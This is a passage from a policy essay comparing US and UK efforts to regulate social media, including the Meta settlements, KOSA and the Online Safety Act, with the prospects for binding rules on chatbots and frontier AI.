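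Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but the case was a test for many others. The companies then settled most of the cases that came close to trial. In May, Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal case from a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules. The next such case, from Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027. In the second Los Angeles case, Meta settled with one teenager days before the trial and with another during jury selection. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

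The largest settlement came on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), Meta agreed to pay the states at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if competitors adopt similar protections. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so even the full amount would average less than 1% of that revenue per year.

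The changes to Facebook and Instagram may matter more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- A limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. It falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms.
- No use between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission, with longer hours if other platforms join.
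- No notifications at night or during school hours, unless the default is changed.
- No display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

Meta must also detect underage users and pay for an independent auditor, who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. These terms are more specific than anything in KOSA, and a court could enforce them once a judge approved the agreement. But they bind only Meta, so teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok or YouTube if those companies do not adopt similar terms.

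The settlement resulted from an investigation that attorneys general of both parties began after the 2021 newspaper reports. Haugen's documents therefore contributed to new protections for children five years later, through the courts instead of Congress. Attorneys general could work together more easily than legislators because they were enforcing existing consumer protection and children's privacy laws and did not need a majority to pass a new one.

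Settlements set no precedent on the main legal question, which is how far Section 230 protects a platform's design. An appeals court could still reject the theory behind the Los Angeles verdict. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta for other conduct, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

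### The federal bills in late 2026

The House passed its own child-safety package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on 29 June. The vote was 267 to 117, only 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the fast procedure the House used. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Platforms would also have to offer new parental controls, including for AI chatbots.

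An earlier version had cleared committee on a party-line vote in March. The bill gained Democratic support after Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, negotiated stronger privacy rules and the right of states to pass stricter laws.

MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal nevertheless declared the revised bill "dead in the Senate" because it contains no duty of care. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the bill could also help companies defend themselves in the lawsuits over harm to children. The harms that Roll Call lists for the House bill mostly involve crimes, while the Senate's KOSA also covers depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which lawful posts may contribute to. KOSA would therefore cover more of parents' worries, but it is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

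Free speech groups opposed the House bill too. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, argued in an article listed under Techdirt's *kosa* that platforms would check everyone's age to avoid liability, even though part of the bill disclaims any requirement to do so. Critics of the GUARD Act had also objected to age checks for every user.

KOSA cleared its Senate committee unanimously on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, one of the three senators who had voted against it in 2024, objected. Members of both chambers called the duty of care a red line (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

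Erin Houchin, a House Republican, has tried to add a minimum age. In September a committee replaced the under-16 ban in her bill with a requirement for parental consent to use younger users' data. She then introduced a new ban with the Democrat Jake Auchincloss, and hoped to include it in a compromise after the midterms. An age limit would avoid the dispute over which harms a platform must prevent, but it would raise the same worry about age checks. Courts would also have to decide whether a state or Congress can keep teenagers away from so much lawful speech. The House and Senate have until early January, when all of these bills expire, to agree on a text.

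## How did the United Kingdom come to regulate social media?

Britain passed the kind of general law on social media that Congress could not agree on. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks on their services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine those that don't. Turning the government's policy paper into law took four and a half years. The parties disagreed about the law more after it took effect than when they passed it.

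### How the idea became a bill

In October 2017 Theresa May's Conservative government published a green paper on internet safety. Green papers set out early ideas for consultation, and this one relied heavily on voluntary action by companies. By May 2018 ministers were planning a code of practice for social media and compulsory reports on how much harmful material platforms carried, according to IICSA, a public inquiry into child sexual abuse. They also promised a white paper, which sets out firmer plans and often comes before a bill.

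Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life a month after the green paper came out. She had seen many posts about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC about this in January 2019, and less than three months later the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, published the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper*. Ministers had promised the paper before Ian Russell spoke, but his account made delay much harder to defend.

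In Kingdon's terms, a worked-out policy was also ready when the public recognised the problem. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and Will Perrin, a former civil servant, had argued that platforms should owe their users a duty of care. Wright told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that they had persuaded him to choose a duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts, which he said goes out of date "almost as soon as you have finished writing it" (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

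Other bereaved parents and children's charities such as the NSPCC kept pressing for legislation. Baroness Kidron, a film director who founded the children's rights group 5Rights, supported them in the Lords, where she sits as a crossbencher (a peer with no party). She worked with peers from several parties to add stricter age checks to the bill and to help coroners obtain a dead child's data from platforms. Labour supported legislation throughout and mostly complained that it was too slow or too weak.

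| Date | Step | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Green paper | Theresa May |
| April 2019 | White paper | Theresa May |
| December 2020 | Full response to the consultation | Boris Johnson |
| May 2021 | Draft bill | Boris Johnson |
| March 2022 | Bill introduced in the Commons | Boris Johnson |
| November 2022 | Duties on "legal but harmful" material for adults dropped | Rishi Sunak |
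| October 2023 | Royal Assent (the bill becomes law) | Rishi Sunak |
| March 2025 | Duties on illegal content take effect | Keir Starmer |
| July 2025 | Duties to protect children take effect | Keir Starmer |

Part of the delay came from parliamentary scrutiny, which led to a broader law. A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft bill in 2021 and wanted it to also cover online flashing, scam advertisements, content promoting self-harm, and flashing images sent to people with epilepsy, according to the IET's *Parliamentarians call for major changes to Online Safety Bill*. The committee also wanted all pornography sites to keep children out, including sites where users cannot post. The final Act deals with all of these.

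Changes of prime minister delayed the bill further. When Johnson resigned in July 2022, the government postponed the remaining Commons debates until December, by which time Liz Truss had taken office and resigned. An American bill might have died in such a period, but this one could continue under each new leader because the Conservatives still had their majority and Parliament had agreed to carry the bill over from one session to the next.

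### Lawful speech and private messages

The consultation response to the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* cited a manifesto promise to make Britain the safest place in the world to be online while defending freedom of expression. These aims conflicted most over material that was legal but harmful to adults, such as some abuse and some posts about self-harm. The bill would have required the largest platforms to state how they treated such material and to follow their own rules. Ministers pointed out that a platform could still choose to allow it, but critics expected companies to delete lawful posts to avoid trouble with Ofcom.

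The critics included Conservatives such as Kemi Badenoch, who said while running for the party leadership in 2022 that the government should not be legislating for hurt feelings. That November Michelle Donelan, Sunak's culture secretary, removed the duties on harmful but lawful material for adults. Large platforms instead had to apply their own terms of service consistently and offer adults tools to filter what they saw. The duties to protect children from such material stayed.

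Other Conservatives thought the bill was too soft. In January 2023, almost 50 of the party's MPs backed an amendment to make senior managers criminally liable for failing to protect children, and ministers accepted a version of it to avoid losing the vote.

The last big dispute was over encryption, because the bill let Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse images, even in private messages. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that even they cannot read them, and both said they would rather leave Britain than weaken the encryption. In September 2023 a minister told the Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where it was technically feasible, and that suitable technology did not yet exist. Both services stayed in Britain even though the Act kept the power.

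American legislators had much the same argument about lawful speech, which helped stop the Kids Online Safety Act in the House. British ministers faced no First Amendment and controlled the Commons timetable, so they could drop the most disputed clause and pass the rest.

### How the duty of care works

The Act covers search engines and services that let users share content with each other, such as social media, forums and dating apps. It applies to any such service with links to the UK, wherever the provider is based. Each provider must assess the risks on its service, then put in place proportionate systems to reduce them. The duty concerns these systems, so one harmful post does not by itself put a provider in breach.

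All services must act against illegal content, with extra duties for "priority offences" such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, which includes keeping them away from pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

A general duty leaves companies unsure what to do, so Ofcom writes codes of practice. A company that follows a code counts as complying, and one that uses another method must be able to show that it works. The minister lays each code before Parliament. In November 2026, for example, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) presented a new code and amendments to four others. They recommend that certain services compare uploads with a database of known abuse images and also use technology to detect images nobody has identified before.

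Ofcom can demand information, investigate and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, the maximum would be about $20 billion if all of its 2025 revenue qualified. Managers can face prosecution in some cases, such as when a company ignores a demand for information. Ofcom can also ask a court to make other businesses withdraw their services from a site or block access to it. This power matters most for foreign companies that refuse to pay fines.

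The fines in the Act's first year were far below the maximum. *Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, 2026) lists fines of £1 million for a company with 18 pornography sites that lacked proper age checks, £50,000 for a site that makes fake nude images, and £20,000 for the message board 4chan, which had ignored a demand for information. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, a much larger company, over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company.

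The Act's effect on children is uncertain. Ofcom found no significant change in their exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began. That is a short time, and exposure might have risen without the Act. Wright similarly suggested to the Lords committee that harms are multiplying while lawmakers try to keep up. But he also said that the Act allows Ofcom to do more than it is prepared to do.

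Woods noticed that Ofcom had concentrated on the measures the Act spelled out, such as age checks and systems for taking content down. This is a weakness of a broad duty, because a cautious regulator may enforce only the specific parts. Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft bill, complained that Ofcom said platforms had no duty to look for illegal content themselves. The codes Murray presented two weeks later partly addressed that complaint. Wright, Woods and Collins all helped to create the Act, so they have some reason to blame the regulator rather than the Act's design. Woodhouse (2026) reports in *The Online Safety Act* that full implementation is not due until mid-2027.

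### The backlash of 2025

Most people first noticed the Act on 25 July 2025, when sites with pornography and some other material had to start checking users' ages. Adults had to scan their faces, upload an identity document or give credit card details. VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose to the top of Apple's download chart. X and Reddit also put some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine behind age checks, the kind of excessive caution critics had predicted. In October, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

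A petition to repeal the Act passed 500,000 signatures, but the government replied that it had no plans to repeal it. Nigel Farage's Reform UK promised repeal within days of the age checks starting, arguing that the Act threatened free speech. Farage admitted he had no perfect alternative for protecting children. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, accused him of siding with people like the sex offender Jimmy Savile.

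In 2023 voters had heard both main parties support the law. Later, a party with growing support told them it was censorship, a strong cue from political elites. The party's pledge to repeal the law is also more credible than it would be in the United States, because a British government with a majority can repeal a law about as easily as an earlier government passed it.

Most of the public did not want repeal. In a YouGov poll taken just after the checks began, about seven in ten Britons supported them, but nearly two-thirds doubted they would stop under-18s reaching pornography. People can reasonably hold both views, since an age limit on alcohol sales is worth having even if some teenagers get round it. Half a million people felt strongly enough to sign the petition, which is a lot for a petition but only about 1% of adults.

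The American government objected too. In August 2025 the State Department used its annual human rights report to criticise limits on free expression in Britain. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to comply with foreign rules, including the British Act. 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it. Ministers still extended the rules in 2026.

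### From "not minded" to a ban for under-16s

In early 2025 the government said it was not inclined to ban under-16s from social media, but it changed its position within 18 months, largely because of pressure in Parliament. Australia's ban took effect in December 2025, and platforms there removed about 4.7 million accounts. By mid-January 2026 more than 60 Labour MPs had asked Starmer to follow Australia, and Badenoch, by then Conservative leader, also wanted a ban. She argued that it would give adults more freedom too, because platforms would no longer have to make everything suitable for children. This fits her earlier objection to rules on what adults may read.

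Starmer's government announced a consultation on 19 January 2026. Two days later the Lords voted by 261 to 150 for an amendment from the Conservative Lord Nash that added a ban to a bill on schools and children's wellbeing. The division list in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) shows 170 Conservatives, 43 Liberal Democrats and 30 crossbenchers in favour. Labour peers cast 134 of the 150 votes against, and only two Labour peers voted for the ban, one of them Luciana Berger of the ControlAI campaign.

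The split reflected loyalty to the government more than opinion about children's use of social media. In *Conservatives win first step in protecting kids online* (2026), the Conservative Party accused Starmer of ordering Labour peers to vote against the amendment and called the consultation a delay. Ministers replied that they disagreed only about how to act.

Campaigners for children were more divided than the politicians. Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered, wanted a ban. But 42 charities, experts and bereaved families signed a joint statement against one. The signatories included the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation, which was set up in Molly Russell's memory. They feared that children would move to less regulated services, then face the worst of social media all at once at 16. They preferred requiring platforms to switch off risky features for younger users.

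5Rights signed the statement too, but its founder, Kidron, voted for Nash's amendment. She seems to have cared more about forcing the government to act than about the ban itself. In Biometric Update's *To ban or not to ban*, she describes the failure to enforce the existing Act as "the context for anything we say".

The Commons rejected the Lords' ban by 307 to 173, and ministers offered instead to take a power to restrict children's access by regulations. The bill went back and forth between the two Houses until late April, when the government promised to use the power. According to DLA Piper's briefing *Online Safety Act* (2026), a progress statement was due within three months and the first regulations within 12 months of that, with six more months allowed if ministers missed the date. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat, put the total at 21 months.

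The Conservatives accepted the compromise, but the Liberal Democrats did not. On 28 April the Lords voted 181 to 91 to defeat their last attempt to resist it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions* (2026). The bill became law the next day. Peers had used an existing government bill to turn a consultation into a duty with a deadline, though they had not won the ban they wanted.

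On 15 June Starmer announced that the government would ban under-16s from social media, following the Australian model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) cites more than 116,000 responses to the consultation and support from nine in ten parents. People chose whether to respond, so the consultation is weaker evidence than a representative poll. A petition against the ban collected 217,682 signatures, more than the 132,000 for an earlier petition in favour.

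Andy Burnham kept the plan when he replaced Starmer. His government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, just over seven months after the Act gave ministers the power. From 26 May 2027, platforms must use "highly effective" age checks to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) lists 11 platforms the government expects the rules to cover, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, X and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the final list in May.

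The rules cover platforms that show people other users' content and have either an endless feed or both persuasive features, such as visible likes, and prominent ways to interact. Messaging apps and educational services are exempt. Adults may have to prove their age again, but the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many won't, for example because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached.

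Ministers plan further regulations by May to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s, and to stop platforms from offering endless feeds to people without an account. They have also promised a new law on phones and tablets. In September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs that Apple and Google had not done enough to stop children from taking and sharing nude images, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. She said she would reconsider the law if the companies solved the problem first.

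Reform wanted to repeal the Online Safety Act, while the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats attacked Labour for being too slow to protect children.

### Bringing chatbots under the Act

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services where people see each other's posts, so it covers only some AI chatbots. It applies to a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share what it produces. A chatbot that does neither falls outside the Act, even if it gives a child the same answer as one that is covered.

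Grok made this gap obvious. Ofcom could investigate X over the sexualised images because users shared them there, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Chatbots are also hard to supervise because conversations with them are private. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), eight in ten British children now use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and some in both groups use them for companionship.

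The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close the gap. On 8 December, the day the under-16 regulations reached Parliament, the government began consulting on how to use that power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that providers would have to assess and take steps to reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images or encouragement to suicide. The same maximum fines would apply. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and AI agents that act for a user.

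These duties would apply only to illegal content. Ministers have separately promised a minimum age of 18 for chatbots designed for sexual or romantic roleplay, and limits on similar features in general chatbots. Neither measure would require developers to test frontier models for the risk that people lose control of them.

The government opened this consultation two days after the business secretary warned that a law on frontier AI could drive the best models away. Ministers seem to worry less that companies will leave over rules on illegal content, which social media platforms already follow. They also don't need a new bill, because Parliament has already granted the power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

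## Is binding regulation more achievable for AI than it was for social media?

By early December 2026, Britain had a general law on social media but none on frontier AI. The United States had no general federal law on either. A fuller comparison includes whether rival parties back the same proposal, whether a law passes, and whether attention lasts through several attempts to legislate.

| Measure | Social media, US | AI, US | Social media, UK | AI, UK |
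|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival parties back the same proposal | Yes on child safety, no on what platforms should remove | Yes on chatbots and some frontier bills | Yes, both main parties supported the 2023 law | Yes among backbenchers and peers, but ministers disagree |
| A statute passes | Three narrow federal laws | No federal law on frontier AI, but laws in three states | Online Safety Act | No law on frontier AI, but a power to regulate chatbots |
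| Attention lasts | Yes, the Kids Online Safety Act is in its third Congress | Too early to tell, because the frontier bills all date from this Congress | Yes, through four prime ministers | Partly, through three prime ministers without a draft bill |

Parties cooperated on both technologies in both countries, but a general law followed only once, after a British government had committed to one, so signs of cooperation deserve some caution. For example, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported a new cross-party group on AI in December. But Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff point out in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that the House has had an AI caucus since 2017 and the Senate since 2019.

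### How the starting date changes the answer

The intervals below run from calendar month to calendar month, so each may be a few weeks out.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook opens to the public, September 2006 | FOSTA-SESTA, April 2018 | 11 years 7 months |
| Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | FOSTA-SESTA, April 2018 | 1 month |
| Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | TikTok law, April 2024 | 6 years 1 month |
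| Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 7 years 2 months |
| Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | No general federal law by December 2026 | 8 years 9 months so far |
| Online Harms White Paper, April 2019 | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 4 years 6 months |
| Online Harms White Paper, April 2019 | Child-safety duties take effect, July 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
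| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 2 years 6 months |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | 2 years 10 months |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | No general frontier law in Congress or Westminster by December 2026 | 4 years 1 month so far |
| Labour's manifesto promise, June 2024 | No government AI bill by December 2026 | 2 years 6 months so far |

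AI regulation looks faster than social media regulation when measured from a product's launch. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, call Facebook's opening to the public in 2006 a pivotal moment. Nearly 15 years later, in May 2021, Florida passed one of the first state laws on how large platforms treat their users. California enacted SB 53 less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

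Most of that lead disappears if the count for social media starts with the first big scandal, the Cambridge Analytica reports, because Florida acted 3 years and 2 months later. By spring 2022, four years after those reports, Congress had passed one narrow law on platforms, FOSTA-SESTA, which the House had approved before the reports appeared. Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress has also passed one narrow law that touches AI, the Take It Down Act, which covers both deepfakes and ordinary photographs. On this count, Congress has been about as slow with AI as it was with social media, and the states have been slightly quicker with AI.

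The scandal is probably the fairer starting point for social media, since few politicians saw anything to regulate in Facebook in 2006. An equivalent date for AI is harder to choose. Senators held their first big hearing on AI within six months of ChatGPT's release, before any comparable scandal. But if the right date is April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in Washington, Congress has had only eight months to act.

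British ministers published a draft online safety bill 25 months after the White Paper. Labour promised binding AI rules 30 months ago and has not published a draft. However, ministers first promised the White Paper in May 2018, three years before the draft bill, and by that measure Labour is not yet late. The business secretary's argument against a law is better evidence than these intervals that Britain has fallen behind.

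### Is public support higher and less partisan?

Support for regulating AI is higher than support for regulating technology companies was, but it is no less partisan. In 2024, 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of major technology companies, while the main 2026 polls on AI found 65% to 76% support for regulation. The party gap was 15 points for technology companies and 13 to 24 points for AI. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ. The most useful contrast is among Republicans, only 45% of whom wanted more regulation of technology companies, while majorities of 53% to 68% wanted it for AI.

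Social media also began as a nonpartisan issue. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, an essay by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS. Opinion began to diverge after the 2016 election, and Frank thinks the split became irreversible in 2021, when platforms banned Donald Trump and vaccine misinformation spread.

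Growing cross-party agreement about the problem with social media didn't produce a law. Anderson found that the share of Democrats who thought social media companies had too much political power rose from 63% in 2020 to 74% in 2024, much closer to the 84% of Republicans who thought so. The Kids Online Safety Act still didn't get a House vote that year.

Members of Congress already seem more divided over AI than voters are. A reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, tried to record how every member felt about AI and found their views strikingly partisan. Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, complained that some Democrats cared more about electricity bills and climate change than about winning the AI race. But none of the Republicans the reporter spoke to opposed all regulation.

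Jacobson and her colleagues offer an explanation for how such divisions develop, based on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills attracted both parties because neither had a settled position and legislators deferred to academics whom both sides trusted. Sponsors could also attach the new issue to an existing policy field where the parties quarrelled less, which the study calls "subsystem shopping". Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party, lobbyists organised, and strict proposals replaced mild ones.

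Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part, and the case studies covered only laws that passed, so they could not show how often partisan conflict had killed a bill. Still, the study suggests AI may have been less partisan mainly because it was new. Britain's experience with social media was similar. The main parties supported the Online Safety Act in 2023, but Reform UK promised to repeal it two years later.

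### Legislators who regret social media

At the Senate's first big AI hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Later that year, according to his office, he warned that AI would be even harder to contain than social media if Congress let it get away. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, told Semafor in June 2026, "We made this mistake with social media companies".

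This regret has put AI on the agenda early, but it has not removed the obstacles that stopped earlier bills. Dick Durbin told the same 2023 hearing that the Senate was designed to slow things down, not to keep pace with rapid innovation. A week later, Carlton and Neikrie (2023), who both worked for groups campaigning to reform social media, warned in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media* that public support for regulating platforms had often failed to become policy. Blumenthal has sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022, but it has not become law.

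People also draw opposite lessons from the same history. Adam Thierer, who proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, told a House committee that the internet thrived because Congress left it largely alone in the 1990s, and that Congress should do the same for AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told senators nearly the reverse, and he argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *Learning From Section 230* that Congress should not give broad immunity to an industry it does not yet understand.

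Carson's point matters because AI companies start with less legal protection. Section 230 covers what other people post, so it probably does not protect what a company's own chatbot writes, though the courts have not settled this. But victims may still lose even if a company has no immunity. Frank notes that software companies have long limited their liability through user agreements and private settlements, and that the law on negligence in software remains poorly defined.

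The failure to regulate platforms may make AI harder to regulate. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare this failure to technical debt, the extra work that accumulates when programmers build on shortcuts. Companies train AI on data from the web and data brokers, and people reach it through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated any of these markets, so the government relies on laws written for other purposes, as it did when it used an export law to restrict Claude Fable 5. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead, which would be harder to get through Congress than another quick fix.

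### Companies, states and free speech

Company leaders have asked for rules in both industries. Mark Zuckerberg did so for social media in 2019, but Dario Amodei's proposals for AI are more specific and would cost his company more. AI companies have also acted sooner on some risks. According to ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers in August 2026, nearly four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta, which bought Instagram in 2012, did not introduce them there until 2024. The article suggests that scrutiny of social media may have pushed AI companies to move faster.

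Voluntary steps are easy to reverse. Luca Belli co-founded a team at Twitter in 2017 that worked on the ethics of its algorithms. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) recalls that social media companies began to give outside researchers access to internal data, but could withdraw it at any time because American law did not require it. Companies can also refuse access to Britain's AI Security Institute, as Anthropic did when it declined to provide a model before release. Frank says that many companies joined a US government scheme for sharing information about cyber security threats, but few shared anything useful.

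State laws are a stronger advantage for AI regulation. California, New York and Illinois have already passed binding rules on frontier developers, and those rules are written for companies that operate nationally. But early state action does not reliably lead to a federal law, since states also passed privacy laws and Congress did not follow with a national one. Britain has no equivalent of these state laws to put pressure on Westminster to legislate.

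The clearest advantage of frontier AI rules over social media rules is that they raise fewer free speech problems. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone hack a power station does not restrict what anyone may say. Disclosure rules can still face First Amendment challenges. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. But a state should find it easier to defend a requirement to report on a model's hacking ability, because such a report mostly concerns technical facts.

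Chatbot rules lose much of this advantage. In Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media. Here Comes AI*, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said the GUARD Act's definition of an AI companion could cover almost every popular chatbot. A teenager might then be unable to ask one about homework or the weather, which Jung thinks would violate the right to receive information. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, which runs a sexual assault hotline, replied that one boy's conversations with ChatGPT had begun with homework and later turned to suicide.

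Minnesota is struggling to enforce recent laws on both AI and social media, according to MPR News' *Why it's hard for states to regulate social media, AI* (2026). The AI law bans tools that create nude images of people without their consent, and the social media law requires mental health warnings. The article also discusses the free-speech limits on such laws.

### How alike are the technologies?

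The most detailed comparison of generative AI and social media is *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) by Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford University. It lists 21 features and finds that the two share 12. Both moderate content, record what users do, learn their preferences and hide how their algorithms reach decisions. One of the nine differences is that a chatbot talks to the user itself, while a social network connects users to each other. Another is that chatbots usually moderate an answer before anyone sees it, whereas platforms mostly act after someone has posted.

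Appel concludes that, for regulation, these differences are mostly of degree, so AI policy can borrow ideas such as mandatory audits and access for researchers. The comparison also suggests that AI regulation will face similar political trouble. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, conservatives accused it of bias, much as they had accused Facebook. Frank therefore expects rules on AI content to "shatter any bipartisan consensus."

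Appel compared how AI and social media handle content. None of the 21 features in the comparison concerns what a model can do outside a conversation, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to build a weapon. The comparison therefore works well for chatbots but poorly for frontier risks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a related criticism of policies that treat AI output as a kind of user post. It argues that this misclassification can hide concentrated power from the law until companies have already made the important design choices.

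Experts told ABC News that even the protections for children in Meta's settlement with the states cannot easily be applied to AI, because young people use it differently. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’ We Are Looking For?* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes a computer model of misinformation during the pandemic, in which the effect of changing how posts are ranked depended on the platform. In the model, ranking posts by popularity cut the average informativeness of what people saw by an estimated 92% on a platform like TikTok, where any post can reach any user. On Reddit, which is divided into moderated groups, changing the ranking had almost no effect. If a single rule on feeds works so differently between platforms, it is a poor guide to regulating a chatbot that has no feed and does not connect users.

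Aviation may be a better model for incidents involving frontier AI. Frank describes an American system in which airlines, manufacturers and regulators share anonymous safety reports through a research organisation, so companies do not have to reveal their mistakes directly to competitors or regulators. This suits AI incidents because the aim is to learn about technical failures before they cause a disaster. Social media is a much less useful model because its worst harms have mostly built up gradually through everyday use.

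Timing may be the similarity that matters most for legislators. *Memetic Capture* (2026) attributes the failure to govern social media algorithms to three things: companies deployed them before rules existed, the people affected had no formal say in their design, and platforms operated across borders while regulators could not. AI companies have also deployed their products before rules existed, and British regulators face the same cross-border problem.

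### What makes AI harder to regulate

Rivalry with China helped Congress regulate social media, because it led to the TikTok law. With AI it mostly has the opposite effect, since American developers are competing with Chinese ones and opponents of regulation can argue that any delay helps China. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who supports safety rules, rejected the trade-off between safety and competitiveness in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). The effect on competition depends on the rule. A compulsory wait before release could let a Chinese developer catch up, but a duty to report incidents would barely slow developers down.

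Politicians also fear that limits on frontier AI would discourage investment and slow growth in other industries, whereas limits on Instagram might cost Meta advertising revenue. This fear is stronger in Britain, which wants data centres and depends on foreign models. Disclosure rules would do little economic harm here too.

AI companies also spend heavily on politics. Technology companies spent an average of $226,000 a day on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, or about $20 million in total, according to an analysis by the non-profit Issue One cited by Rep. Jake Auchincloss's office (2026). Some of that lobbying concerned social media and other subjects. The AI super PACs added tens of millions in campaign spending. But some of that money supported stricter rules, and advocates of platform regulation never had an industry ally of that size. In Britain, where the law caps election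 spending, companies depend more on access to ministers.

Technical change is a more serious problem. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in the states. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". Brookings, which published the essay, summarises his remedy as overseeing how a technology's owners behave rather than specifying the technology itself.

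Britain's duty of care follows this approach, but it was slow to take effect. If Parliament began work on an AI law in January 2027 and took as long as it did to get from the White Paper to the child-safety duties, the new duties would start in April 2033. A law that sets a general duty might still fit the models of 2033, but it would come too late for those released in the meantime. Governments can shorten the wait by giving regulators emergency powers at once, as the SAFE AI Act would.

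Some legislators care most about AI's risks to children, others about jobs, electricity or loss of control. This disagreement is probably less of an obstacle to binding regulation than it looks, because a law on chatbots and a law on testing frontier models do not contradict each other the way the parties' demands about social media posts do. But they compete for legislative time, and a party can claim to have dealt with AI after passing only one of them.

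### Is Congress repeating itself?

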